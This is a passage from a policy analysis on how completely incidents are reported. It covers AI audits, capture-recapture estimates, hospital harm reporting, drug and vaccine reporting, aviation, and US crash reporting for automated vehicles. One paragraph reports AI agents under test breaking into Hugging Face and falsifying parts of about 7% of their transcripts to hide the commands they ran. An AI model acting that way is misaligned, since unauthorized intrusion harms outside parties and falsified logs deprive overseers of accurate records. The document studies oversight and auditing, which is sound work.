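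Most of these incidents were not the kind of harm that AI incident laws cover. Among the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, about half involved slow or failing services and a third involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, including 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned. Companies could well be worse at detecting harmful advice or discrimination, since Sidhu and colleagues note that companies may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects and depend on the people affected to report them.

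The detection figures also leave out incidents that nobody noticed. They credit each incident to either people or monitors, so they don't show how many both detected. Companies could easily record that overlap. Suppose monitors open 617 tickets and people open another 383. If people had also detected 500 of the monitors' incidents, capture-recapture would estimate a total of about 1,090 incidents, of which the company would have recorded about 92%. If people had detected only 300 of them, the estimated total would be about 1,400 and the recorded share about 71%. Both percentages would still be too high where failures are hard for both people and monitors to detect.

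### What an auditor of a developer could sample

An auditor can check a developer's reports against several kinds of record. Internal incident tickets would show which known incidents the company failed to report. Customer complaints would reveal incidents that users described but staff never opened a ticket for. To find incidents that nobody noticed, the auditor would have to read transcripts of conversations and of agents' work, which raises privacy concerns.

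Transcripts are also hard to sample because serious incidents are rare. Suppose 100 million conversations include 1,000 incidents. An auditor would have to read 10 million random conversations to find 100 incidents, the number needed for a standard error of 10%. If the developer's safety software has flagged 100,000 conversations that contain 800 of the incidents, the auditor could find about 100 by reading 12,500 of the flagged conversations.

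An auditor who read 12,500 unflagged conversations would probably find no incidents. If so, by the rule of three, the unflagged conversations could still contain up to about 24,000 incidents. The auditor would learn very little about what the software misses, though a good deal about whether the company reports what its software flags. Another AI model could read far more conversations than a person, but it would add little if it missed the same incidents as the developer's software.

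A sample of logs covers only the incidents that were logged. If staff reported 40% of the logged incidents, but 20% of all incidents left neither a log entry nor a report, true completeness would be 32%.

Incomplete logs have already complicated one investigation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, noted that its earlier set of transcripts was incomplete and returned to OpenAI's premises in August for a more comprehensive set. Redwood Research, which published an account of the same investigation, reported that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined by making it look as if they had run a different command.

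### Estimating the actions that no log recorded

Capture-recapture can also estimate how much is missing from the logs. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested this for AI agents' actions, such as changing a customer's record or sending an email. The main test used three sources. Two were logs, one kept by the program making the requests and the other by the system receiving them. The third was the end state, which consisted of the customer records and sent emails that existed when the agents finished. An action that an agent later undid would leave no trace in the end state.

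For 15 to 45 seconds of each run, Theodoro shut down the software that forwarded the two logs, so both lost entries at the same time. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them were missing from all three sources. Merging the sources and counting distinct actions typically gave a total 22 too low, while the capture-recapture estimate was typically off by four.

The 95% confidence interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 valid runs. Theodoro had planned 300 runs and excluded 23, mostly for timing faults on the laptop that ran the test. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate falls from 97% to 90%, and the result no longer clearly meets the target set in advance.

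Theodoro concludes that the method needs six conditions to hold. In simulations where they held, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. The table shows how often the interval contained the true number when a condition didn't hold.

| Condition | Success rate without it |
|---|---|
| No readable counter already numbers every action | Not applicable: an auditor could read the total from the counter |
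| An exact identifier links entries about the same action | 89% in one simulated workplace, 40% in another |
| At least two logs list every action separately, and neither loses a whole batch at once | 76% with unlisted batch actions; 34–61% when batches vanished together |
| One source is of a different kind, such as the end state | 4% |
| The end state shows actions missing from both logs as often as it shows other actions | 19% |
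| The confidence interval allows for losing many entries in a row | 56% |

The 19% came from a simulation in which losses were only a fifth higher for actions that the end state couldn't show. The intervals were barely wider than before, so an auditor would have had no warning from the results. Theodoro argues that the conditions have to be checked by reviewing how a company has set up its logs, because the estimate won't show that one of them has failed.

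All the data are synthetic. AI models worked through invented office tasks, and the main test replayed recordings of those sessions. The tasks were designed so that about two-fifths of the actions would leave no trace in the end state. In the main test, log entries were lost to real software outages, but the other four studies simulated the losses. Nothing in the main test deleted or altered entries on purpose, unlike in the Hugging Face case, where agents did so. The method counts actions of every kind, so an auditor can't use it to find out how many of the missing ones were harmful.

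The 4% result is still a useful warning for anyone auditing a developer. Without the end state, Theodoro had only the two activity logs, and the estimates from them were too low by 54 actions on average because both logs had lost entries in the same outages. This can happen whenever two logs pass through the same company's systems. For agents that act on outside systems, an auditor could look for records kept by those systems, such as a bank's payment records or the access logs of a website that an agent visited. Matching those records to the developer's logs would be much easier if every action carried an identifier that both sides kept.

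## Comparative evidence on voluntary and mandatory reporting

A legal duty to report increases coverage by bringing in hospitals, airlines or companies that would not have volunteered. Its effect on case completeness is harder to predict. A hospital that must report serious harm may still fail to notice it, decide that the rule doesn't apply, or choose not to report it. Distinguishing between these reasons requires an independent count of incidents, and some of the most detailed counts come from medicine.

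### What hospitals recorded and what they had to report

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has made such a count twice. The first time, it reviewed the records of 780 randomly chosen Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Medicare is the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Nurses and coders picked out suspicious cases, and physicians then identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG asked the hospitals whether their staff had reported each event, and got answers about 293.

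HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that hospitals' incident reporting systems contained 40 of 293 patient harm events (14%), although all 189 hospitals that replied had such a system. Reporting was no better for the most serious events, as staff had reported only 2 of the 18 that led to death or permanent disability.

Medicare required hospitals to track harm to patients but did not define which events counted, and staff often had a narrower idea of harm than the reviewers did. Administrators said that for 62% of all events, staff probably did not think there was anything to report, often because nobody had made a visible mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff normally reported but had missed. Reporting all of those would have raised the share of events captured from 14% to 38%.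 Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. A fall happens at a particular moment, and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas a catheter infection develops over days and is easy to accept as routine.

About half the states also collected reports from hospitals, and most of those states specified which events hospitals had to report. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* (2012) checked how many of the same 293 events hospitals had reported to a state.

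| What happened to the harm event | Share of events |
|---|---|
| The state had no reporting system | 39.6% |
| The state had a system, but its rules did not require a report | 48.5% |
| The hospital had to report the event but had no internal record of it | 10.6% |
| The hospital had an internal record but did not report to the state | 0.3% |
| The hospital reported to the state | 1.0% |

The 1% figure understates hospitals' compliance with the law because nearly nine in ten events were outside any state's requirements. Even full compliance would have brought in only 12% of events. Hospitals reported 3 of the 35 reportable events, a compliance rate of about 9%. The small number of events makes the 95% confidence interval wide, from roughly 2% to 23%.

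Pennsylvania required hospitals to report all harm, however minor. The state accounted for 22 of the 35 reportable events and all three that were reported. Its broad definition therefore greatly increased the number of events that hospitals had to report, but they still did not report 19 of the 22.

HHS OIG concluded that hospitals were mostly failing to identify harm, rather than hiding harm they knew about. For 31 of the 32 missing reports, the hospital had no internal record either. Six of the 32 events had contributed to a patient's death. Fines for late or missing reports would do little to get such events reported unless they also led hospitals to look harder for harm.

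### The second count

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, and published the results in 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals answered questions about 266 events and had missed 49% of them. HHS OIG couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%. That leaves 94 events, or 35%, that hospitals had definitely captured.

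HHS OIG regards this as a sign of improvement on the earlier 14%, and it probably is. But the second count also included events that hospitals had found through other surveillance systems. Hospitals had flagged 54% of the captured events through medical record reviews and 40% through real-time patient monitoring. They may have become better at searching for harm without their staff reporting it more often.

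Staff still had a narrow idea of harm and didn't count 46% of the missed events as harm. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that staff thought their hospital should have captured only 8% of the events it missed.

A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), looked only at the 94 events that hospitals knew about. Hospitals had to report 15 of them to a state or to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, but reported five. This weakens the earlier conclusion that the main problem is failing to notice harm, since hospitals knew about all 15 events and still didn't report ten of them.

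Some hospitals had misread the rules. One didn't report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but reviewers determined that it had developed more than three days after admission. Hospitals reported four of the nine events that CMS required and one of the eight that states required (two events fell under both). CMS can cut a hospital's Medicare payments for failing to report, but the numbers are too small to attribute the difference to that penalty. HHS OIG counted an answer of "don't know" as not reported, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

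The same memo contains a rare comparison of mandatory and voluntary reporting within the same group of hospitals. The hospitals reported 33% of the known events they were required to report and 9% (7 of 79) of those they weren't. A requirement to report appears to make a report nearly four times as likely. However, the requirements tend to cover the most serious and clearly defined kinds of harm, which hospitals might report more often anyway. The 9% also excludes reports to patient safety organisations, which analyse incidents for hospitals under legal confidentiality.

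An AI regulator would also need to distinguish harmful events that the law doesn't cover from covered events that developers fail to report. If a law covers only deaths and serious injuries, a developer that reports ten of 1,000 harmful events may have complied fully or hardly at all, depending on how many of the 1,000 met the legal definition. An auditor should therefore classify each event against that definition before calculating a compliance rate.

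### Before and after a new duty

Mandatory reporting by Canadian hospitals under Vanessa's Law began on a single date, which allows a before-and-after comparison. Previously, only manufacturers and importers had to report serious drug reactions, while doctors and patients could report voluntarily, according to Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations* (2019). Since 16 December 2019, hospitals have had 30 days to report each serious drug reaction or medical device incident, according to Health Canada's *Serious adverse drug reactions and medical device incidents reported by Canadian hospitals*.

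Hospitals' share of all reports nationally rose from 1.3% to 9%, according to Health Canada's *Evaluation of the Pharmaceutical Drugs Program* (2024), as quoted by the news site Western Standard. If everyone else kept sending the same number, hospitals would have sent about 7.5 times as many as before.

A study of one hospital seems to contradict this. Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues (2024), in *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, read 500 randomly chosen patient records from a heart and lung hospital in Quebec, 125 for each year from 2018 to 2021. They found 302 serious adverse events and no sign that staff had reported any of them to Health Canada, before or after the law. They concluded that the law had minimal impact.

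The sample was too small to support that conclusion. The hospital's internal registry recorded 76 reports from staff in the two years after the law took effect, across 32,000 hospital stays. At that rate, the 250 records from 2020 and 2021 would contain 0.6 reports on average, so finding none is unsurprising. A sample of this size could easily have missed a sevenfold increase from a very low level.

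The study is much better evidence that completeness was still very low. Those 250 records contained 162 serious events. If the other stays were similar, the 32,000 stays would have had about 20,700 serious events, and the 76 reports would be about 0.4% of them. The true share is probably higher, because Lavallée and colleagues counted any undesirable medical development in a patient on medication as an adverse event unless something showed otherwise. Many of the hospital's patients had heart and lung disease, so many of those events may have come from the disease rather than a drug.

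Lavallée and colleagues cite a similar increase in Japan, where reports of suspected vaccine reactions in one database rose from an average of 231 a year to 1,227 after new rules on reporting. The increase doesn't show what share of reactions doctors were reporting, and the number of vaccinations or the amount of public concern may also have changed.

The Canadian and Japanese figures suggest that a duty to report can multiply the number of reports while leaving most cases unreported. A regulator that makes AI incident reporting mandatory should therefore expect the number of reports to jump even if AI is no more harmful than before. Figures from the first years under the new rule can't be compared with those from the voluntary years, much as the FBI's 2021 figures can't be compared with earlier ones.

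*Developing and implementing a new health information technology innovation*, an account of a Canadian software project, offers one explanation for the low completeness. It reports that many hospitals responded to the law by setting up separate reporting systems and running education campaigns, although earlier work elsewhere had suggested that legal mandates and education would have limited success. The project, ActionADE, instead built reporting into software that clinicians in British Columbia already used for patient care and gave hospitals a way to automate their reports to Health Canada. AI companies could do something similar by having their monitoring software draft a report whenever it opens a ticket for a serious incident, though this would help only with incidents the software detects.

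### Medicines, vaccines and the effect of severity

Drug regulators have long depended on spontaneous reports, which arrive only if a doctor, patient or company suspects that a medicine caused harm. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared such reports with a more intensive search for the same reactions. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

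This range makes it risky to correct a count with a standard multiplier. A regulator should multiply its count by about 17 if doctors report 6% of reactions, by 5.6 if they report 18%, and by 50 if they report 2%. If it always used 17, it would be wrong by a factor of about three or more in half of the studies.

Severity had a mixed effect. In the general practice studies with figures for both, median under-reporting was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious ones. In hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. It was 85% in 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, where doctors presumably had a better idea of what to look for.

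Vaccine reports show a much clearer difference. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) accepts reports from doctors, manufacturers and the public, some voluntary and some required by federal law. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 2020) estimated what share of cases of two serious conditions was reported to VAERS and compared the results with earlier estimates for other conditions.

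| Event after vaccination | Share that reached VAERS |
|---|---|
| Rash after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine | under 1% |
| Anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) after six vaccines in ordinary use | 13–27% |
| Anaphylaxis after the 2009 pandemic influenza vaccine | 76% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder) after three vaccines | 12–64% |
| Intussusception (a bowel obstruction) after a rotavirus vaccine | 47% |
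| Polio caused by the oral polio vaccine | 68% |

For anaphylaxis and Guillain-Barré syndrome, Miller and colleagues divided VAERS reports per million doses by the rate in a network of healthcare organisations with linked electronic records. They did not match individual cases, so some reports may describe cases that the network would not have counted. Some reference rates are also very uncertain. For example, the 64% estimate for Guillain-Barré syndrome after a papillomavirus vaccine depends on a single case among 2.8 million doses.

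The figure for anaphylaxis was high in 2009, when health agencies were actively asking doctors to report. Such requests may matter as much as a legal rule. Doctors who saw anaphylaxis after the other vaccines faced the same emergency and could use the same reporting system, but reports captured only about a fifth of those cases.

Miller and colleagues also estimate that, among young and middle-aged men, VAERS captured 55% of US military cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 2009 vaccine and 15% of civilian ones. They suggest that military policy on reporting may explain the high military figure. The comparison gives only weak support for mandatory reporting because it is based on five military cases and eight civilian ones. The military reporting rate was 3.6 times the civilian rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 12, so chance alone could explain the difference.

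Severe harm was much more likely than a rash to be reported to VAERS, but severity made no such difference in the Medicare hospitals. This is probably because severity prompts a report only when someone also suspects the cause. If a child develops polio soon after a polio vaccine, people will readily suspect the vaccine. If an elderly patient bleeds to death on blood thinners, the harm is just as serious, but staff may regard it as a known complication of treatment.

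The same difference will affect AI incidents. A duty to report deaths caused by AI could produce fairly complete data on workers killed by robots but very incomplete data on emergency patients who die after an AI tool wrongly ranks them as low priority.

### Confidential reports in aviation

Advocates of voluntary reporting usually point to aviation. Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers use the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to report errors and hazards, including their own mistakes. NASA runs the system for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and removes identifying details from the reports. The FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim note that the system has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975 and has provided safety information unavailable from any other source.

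NASA warns users of the database not to infer how common a problem is from the number of reports, because reporting is voluntary. The count gives only the minimum number of times the problem occurred.

Trends in voluntary reports are also unreliable. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) cites a study of US commercial aviation in which past accidents helped to predict later voluntary reports. If a crash prompts pilots to report hazards they would previously have ignored, the number of reports rises even though flying is no more dangerous. A well-publicised AI failure could have the same effect on a voluntary AI reporting system.

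Confidentiality doesn't guarantee participation either. US railway regulators copied ASRS and also asked NASA to run their system. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 railway companies (about 3%) joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. The companies that joined may have carried more than 3% of rail traffic.

Civil aviation accidents fall under stricter rules. An international agreement requires countries to investigate accidents on their territory and publish a final report. Of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023, 57% had a published final report, according to a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization that Kolomiiets cites. The paper attributes the missing reports to a lack of capacity in some countries and uneven compliance with the agreement.

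About 116 of the 269 accidents (43%) lack a public explanation of what went wrong, which is the information most useful for preventing another one. These accidents did not necessarily go unreported. Experts already knew about all 269, and an accident without a final report can still be in a database through a preliminary report or some other source. A mandatory system for AI could also leave incidents unexplained if companies sent their notices on time but nobody had the staff to investigate them.

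### Counting and learning

People who favour voluntary, confidential systems can accept nearly all of this evidence. They would say that a safety system exists to prevent future accidents, and that one frank account may help more with this than many completed forms. Hospital administrators expressed a similar view in 2012, when HHS OIG interviewed them at the 34 hospitals whose staff had reported an event. Of these, 22 said that under-reporting made their measurements of harm inaccurate. Administrators still relied on the reports, mainly because staff who had been present could describe the circumstances in a way that other sources could not.

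Near misses strengthen this argument because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm, and a separate estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A near miss may reveal the same fault as an accident without anyone getting hurt. A duty to report near misses would also be hard to enforce. They often leave no injured person, insurance claim or death certificate, so an auditor has few independent records to check.

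Fear of punishment can stop people from giving these accounts. Kolomiiets cites interviews with pilots in Greece who described worries about blame, stigma and their careers. Wei and Heim note that when the law requires an organisation to pass on reports with names attached, the fear of being identified can also affect what employees report internally. The organisation might then tell the regulator about every incident it knows of, but learn of fewer incidents.

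One argument for mandatory reporting is that it covers organisations that would not report voluntarily. In the railway example, 97% of companies submitted no reports to a voluntary system, and promising confidentiality could not reveal what was happening at those companies. Mandatory reporting also gives regulators a steady supply of reports. Wei and Heim cite an analysis estimating that 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database come from manufacturers, which submit them because the law requires it.

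Mandatory reporting may also reduce harm directly. A study cited by Wei and Heim found that when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average. Companies may have taken more care with data once they knew they would have to report a breach. Some of the state laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. These results measure harm to consumers rather than the number of reports, so they suggest that a reporting requirement can be worthwhile even if the resulting count is incomplete.

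An organisation can learn from a single failure without counts, but it needs them to decide which failures to fix first and to check whether its fixes worked. Some of the hospital administrators worried that under-reporting sent money towards problems that are easy to see, such as falls, and away from complications that develop slowly, such as blood clots. Ten of the 34 said that their data were sometimes hard to interpret, since a rise in reports could mean more harm or better reporting.

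Reporting an event doesn't guarantee that the hospital learns from it either. In the first study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff reported and changed a policy or practice after five. In the second study, hospitals investigated 17 of the 48 captured events that HHS OIG had enough information to assess, and made improvements after 11, as Fierce Healthcare reports.

Much of the disagreement between the two sides disappears once they specify the type of event. The case for mandatory reporting is strong for deaths and serious injuries, because a regulator needs to know about every one. No rule can produce a complete count of near misses and small errors, so candour matters more for those. The difficult cases are in between, such as an AI agent that deletes a customer's files and then restores them from a backup. Mandatory reporting would probably produce a brief, legally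 cautious report of such an event, while a confidential voluntary system might produce a detailed report or none.

### When each design suits

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems try to serve both accountability and learning, because the two goals call for different design choices. An employee is unlikely to volunteer a mistake to an agency that may impose a fine for it, but an agency that promises never to act on reports can't use them to hold a company responsible.

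The table sets out the conditions that favour each design in their analysis.

| | Mandatory reporting | Voluntary, confidential reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Accountability for harm | Learning how to prevent it |
| Type of event | Deaths, serious injuries and other severe harm | Near misses, hazards and less serious events |
| Who reports | Mostly companies and other organisations | Often employees who fear blame |
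| Who receives the reports | A regulator that can investigate and penalise | An agency with no power to punish |
| Reporter's identity | Usually known to the regulator | Removed before anyone shares the report |
| Typical weakness | Organisations exploit vague definitions | Organisations decline to take part |

Vague definitions can make a reporting requirement ineffective even when the regulator has strong powers. In one example from Wei and Heim, US car manufacturers had to give the regulator documents about safety defects, but the rules were unclear about which documents counted. Manufacturers denied that problems were related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for problems the regulator had identified.

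Members of the public have no duty to report and usually no mistake of their own to hide, but they may not know whom to tell. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. Complaints about AI are therefore likely to go to the company whose app the person was using, which may not be the company that built the model. A reporting duty that applied only to model developers would miss these complaints unless the app's owner passed them on.

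The nine case studies are better evidence of how industries report incidents than of how well their reporting systems work. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting systems and didn't measure how complete each system's reports were, so their analysis can't show that switching from one design to the other would raise completeness by any particular amount.

Aviation's voluntary reporting model may not transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, even though investigators might need it to understand an incident. Some of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. Close cooperation between the regulator and the companies helped in aviation, but in AI it could lead the regulator to serve the companies' interests. Harm from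 a general-purpose model can also occur in a bank, a school or a hospital, so a reporting system would have to deal with far more kinds of organisation than the FAA does.

Refusals to participate would also leave larger gaps in coverage in AI than on the railways, because a few developers account for most AI use. Mandatory reporting can prevent these gaps. Some proposals would add a confidential channel for developers' employees, which could reveal failures that the official reports omit.

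## Crash reports for automated vehicles under a federal order

Hospitals often failed to report harm because staff hadn't recognised it. A self-driving car's crash is harder to miss, and many of these cars record what happened. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required the vehicles' makers and operators to report crashes since June 2021, under a rule called the Standing General Order. After more than five years, companies still learn of some fatal crashes weeks late, and NHTSA still doesn't use the order to collect the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

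### Who reports, and which crashes

NHTSA first served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and AI developers, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). By 2026 the list had 106 names, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Every company on the list must report, so the data have no sampling error, but a new company does not have to report until NHTSA adds it.

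The order covers driver assistance and automated driving. Driver assistance, known in the industry as Level 2, can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human has to watch the road throughout. Automated driving, Levels 3 to 5, does all of the driving, at least under some conditions, and includes robotaxis.

A crash counts if it happened on a public road and the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over. The 30-second window covers crashes in which the system handed control back just before impact. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a failed attempt to switch the system on also counts as engagement. A crash counts whether or not the system caused it, and a company must report an alleged crash even if it hasn't verified the facts.

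### What the amendments did to the count

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, made no substantive change. The second, which took effect in May 2023, added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The original order had required reports of tow-away and airbag crashes within one day, but NHTSA (2021) had already decided to allow five days, which gives companies more time to report these crashes but does not exempt them from reporting.

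The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, removed some crashes from the count altogether.

| Type of crash | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | One day, with an update within ten days | Five days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | One day, with an update within ten days | Five days |
| An airbag deploys | Five days | Five days |
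| Tow-away, automated driving | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away, driver assistance | Five days | No report |
| Other automated-driving crash with damage above $1,000 | Monthly | Monthly |
| Automated vehicle hits something, damage of $1,000 or less | Monthly | Monthly |
| Another vehicle hits the automated vehicle, damage of $1,000 or less | Monthly | No report |
| No crashes that month | Nil return | No report |

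Suppose a robotaxi company used to report 100 crashes a month, and in 30 of them another driver had bumped a waiting robotaxi and caused a few hundred dollars of damage. From July 2025 the company would report only 70, although its cars were no safer. A researcher who wants one series across the change should keep only the crashes that both versions of the order cover, such as deaths, hospital cases and airbag deployments.

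NHTSA left the order unchanged in 2026. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) responds to 14 comments on renewing the collection, most of which supported it but proposed changes. One reason NHTSA gave for keeping the 30-second window was that changing it would make trends harder to compare with earlier versions of the order. That is a good reason, and it would also have applied to the thresholds NHTSA changed a year earlier. The current order runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

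### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

The duty to report begins when a company receives "notice" of a crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly, to include data from the vehicle, news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. But a company that receives no notice of a crash has no duty to report it, and the order doesn't require companies to look for crashes.

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show that a manufacturer can be slow to learn of a crash. In both, a Ford using BlueCruise, a driver assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, hit a stationary car. Ford learned of the first crash, in San Antonio, two weeks later from a social media post, according to Consumer Reports (2026). It learned of the second, in Philadelphia, a month later, when investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, called to ask about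 it.

Ford had a lot of data from these cars. In San Antonio, NTSB investigators found that one of its data programmes had recorded where the driver was looking until six seconds before the impact. In Philadelphia, the car began an automatic emergency call about two seconds after the crash. The call included the status of the airbags and seat belts but not whether BlueCruise was on, and the investigators couldn't confirm that the local emergency services received it. Ford's programmes existed to evaluate how BlueCruise performed, and NTSB investigators noted that the programmes didn't transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment.

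These deaths occurred on major highways and police attended, so they should be among the easiest events to count. A crash that deploys an airbag but hurts nobody is much easier to miss. NHTSA acknowledges on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that manufacturers may not hear of a crash in a privately owned car unless the owner contacts them. Even then, the crash may go unreported if the owner doesn't mention that the system was on.

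Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, and the NTSB want different remedies. Consumer Reports proposes requiring any company technically able to receive data from its vehicles to identify and report crashes. NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require every new car with Level 2 assistance to notify its manufacturer of reportable crashes. The Consumer Reports proposal would cover cars already on the road, but it could discourage manufacturers from building data links, because a link would bring new duties. The NTSB's would avoid that problem but take years to reach most cars. In May 2026, NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that the definition already covers information from any source.

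### Silence and duplicates

Until June 2025, companies with no crashes to report had to file a monthly form saying so, known as a nil return. NHTSA dropped this requirement to save work. The previous version of the order named about 114 companies, which could have filed at most about 1,370 nil returns a year. NHTSA now expects 9,574 reports and updates annually. Without nil returns, a company that files nothing could have had no crashes or a failed data link.

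The same amendment ended most duplicate reporting. Previously, a robotaxi's manufacturer, software developer and fleet operator could all report the same crash. Now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. NHTSA found that duplicates added little to its investigations and sometimes caused confusion. Some duplicates remain, and NHTSA links matching reports with a shared incident number, but this can fail if a field such as the vehicle identification number is wrong or missing.

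Removing duplicate reports avoids double counting but also removes a possible check on completeness. If a developer and an operator each had to report independently, the crashes that only one of them reported would reveal gaps in the other's reporting. Capture-recapture would estimate the total number of crashes poorly, because companies that work together usually hear of the same ones, but a list of mismatches would still be useful.

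### Late reports from Tesla

A report can also arrive long after the crash. NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla on 19 August 2025 because the company had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and told NHTSA that it had fixed the problem (Claims Journal, 2025).

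A long delay between a crash and its report doesn't by itself violate the order, because the deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash. In an October 2025 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA therefore listed more than 100 reports and asked when Tesla had first learned of each crash. The source listed in some of the reports was an "Internal Data Process Review", which suggests that Tesla found those crashes by going back through data it already had. NHTSA also asked about failures in Tesla's databases and in its cars' communication modules, and why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which NHTSA knew about from a newspaper.

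NHTSA gave Tesla until 21 November 2025 to answer the letter, which is a request for information, not a finding that Tesla broke the order. Late or missing reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the maximum daily penalty, a company would reach the cap with 100 reports that were each 50 days late.

Delays also distort trends. If a company discovers 100 old crashes in one month, a chart of crashes by report date shows a surge. A chart by crash date avoids this, but its most recent months will look too safe until the late reports arrive.

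### The Cruise penalty and hidden fields

The best-known enforcement case involved an incomplete report. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA but left out the dragging. In September 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and accept closer oversight of its reporting. That November, the US Justice Department announced that Cruise had admitted filing a false report and would pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

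A measure of field completeness would not have caught this, because Cruise had filled in the description of the crash. NHTSA has declined to require independent verification of reports, partly because verification would delay them. It relies instead on police reports, news stories and complaints to find omissions, and on its power to investigate.

Reports can also go out of date. A company must file an update if it learns something materially new about a serious crash, but it has no duty to look for new information. If a passenger dies in hospital three weeks after the crash and nobody tells the company, the report will still show an injury. NHTSA expects updates for 9% of driver assistance crashes and 4% of serious automated-driving crashes.

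Outside researchers see less than NHTSA does because companies may claim confidentiality for the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. These are among the most useful details for working out what went wrong. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three additional fatal US crashes in which one of Tesla's two systems was reportedly engaged, and questions how much the public can learn from the redacted records. Some reports give the type of automation only as "Unknown, see Narrative". NHTSA leaves these out of its charts, and if the company has also redacted the narrative, outside researchers cannot classify them.

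Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA replies that federal law prevents it from releasing protected business information, though it will keep reviewing what companies have withheld.

### Crashes without miles

NHTSA expects 5,425 initial reports a year about automated driving and 3,704 about driver assistance. Although driver assistance is already in millions of cars, these totals don't show that it is far safer. About 2,600 of the automated-driving reports concern minor crashes that driver assistance companies don't have to report, and robotaxi operators monitor their fleets much more closely than carmakers monitor private cars. The order also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive.

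Several organisations have asked for mileage data. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers report the miles their vehicles cover with automation switched on, along with crashes. In 2026 it closed that recommendation as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded", and its new recommendations to NHTSA don't mention mileage. NHTSA says the order is an early-warning system for defects and was not designed for comparing companies. It can request mileage when it investigates.

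NHTSA is largely right about early warning, but it also uses the reports to understand emerging crash trends, which requires mileage data.

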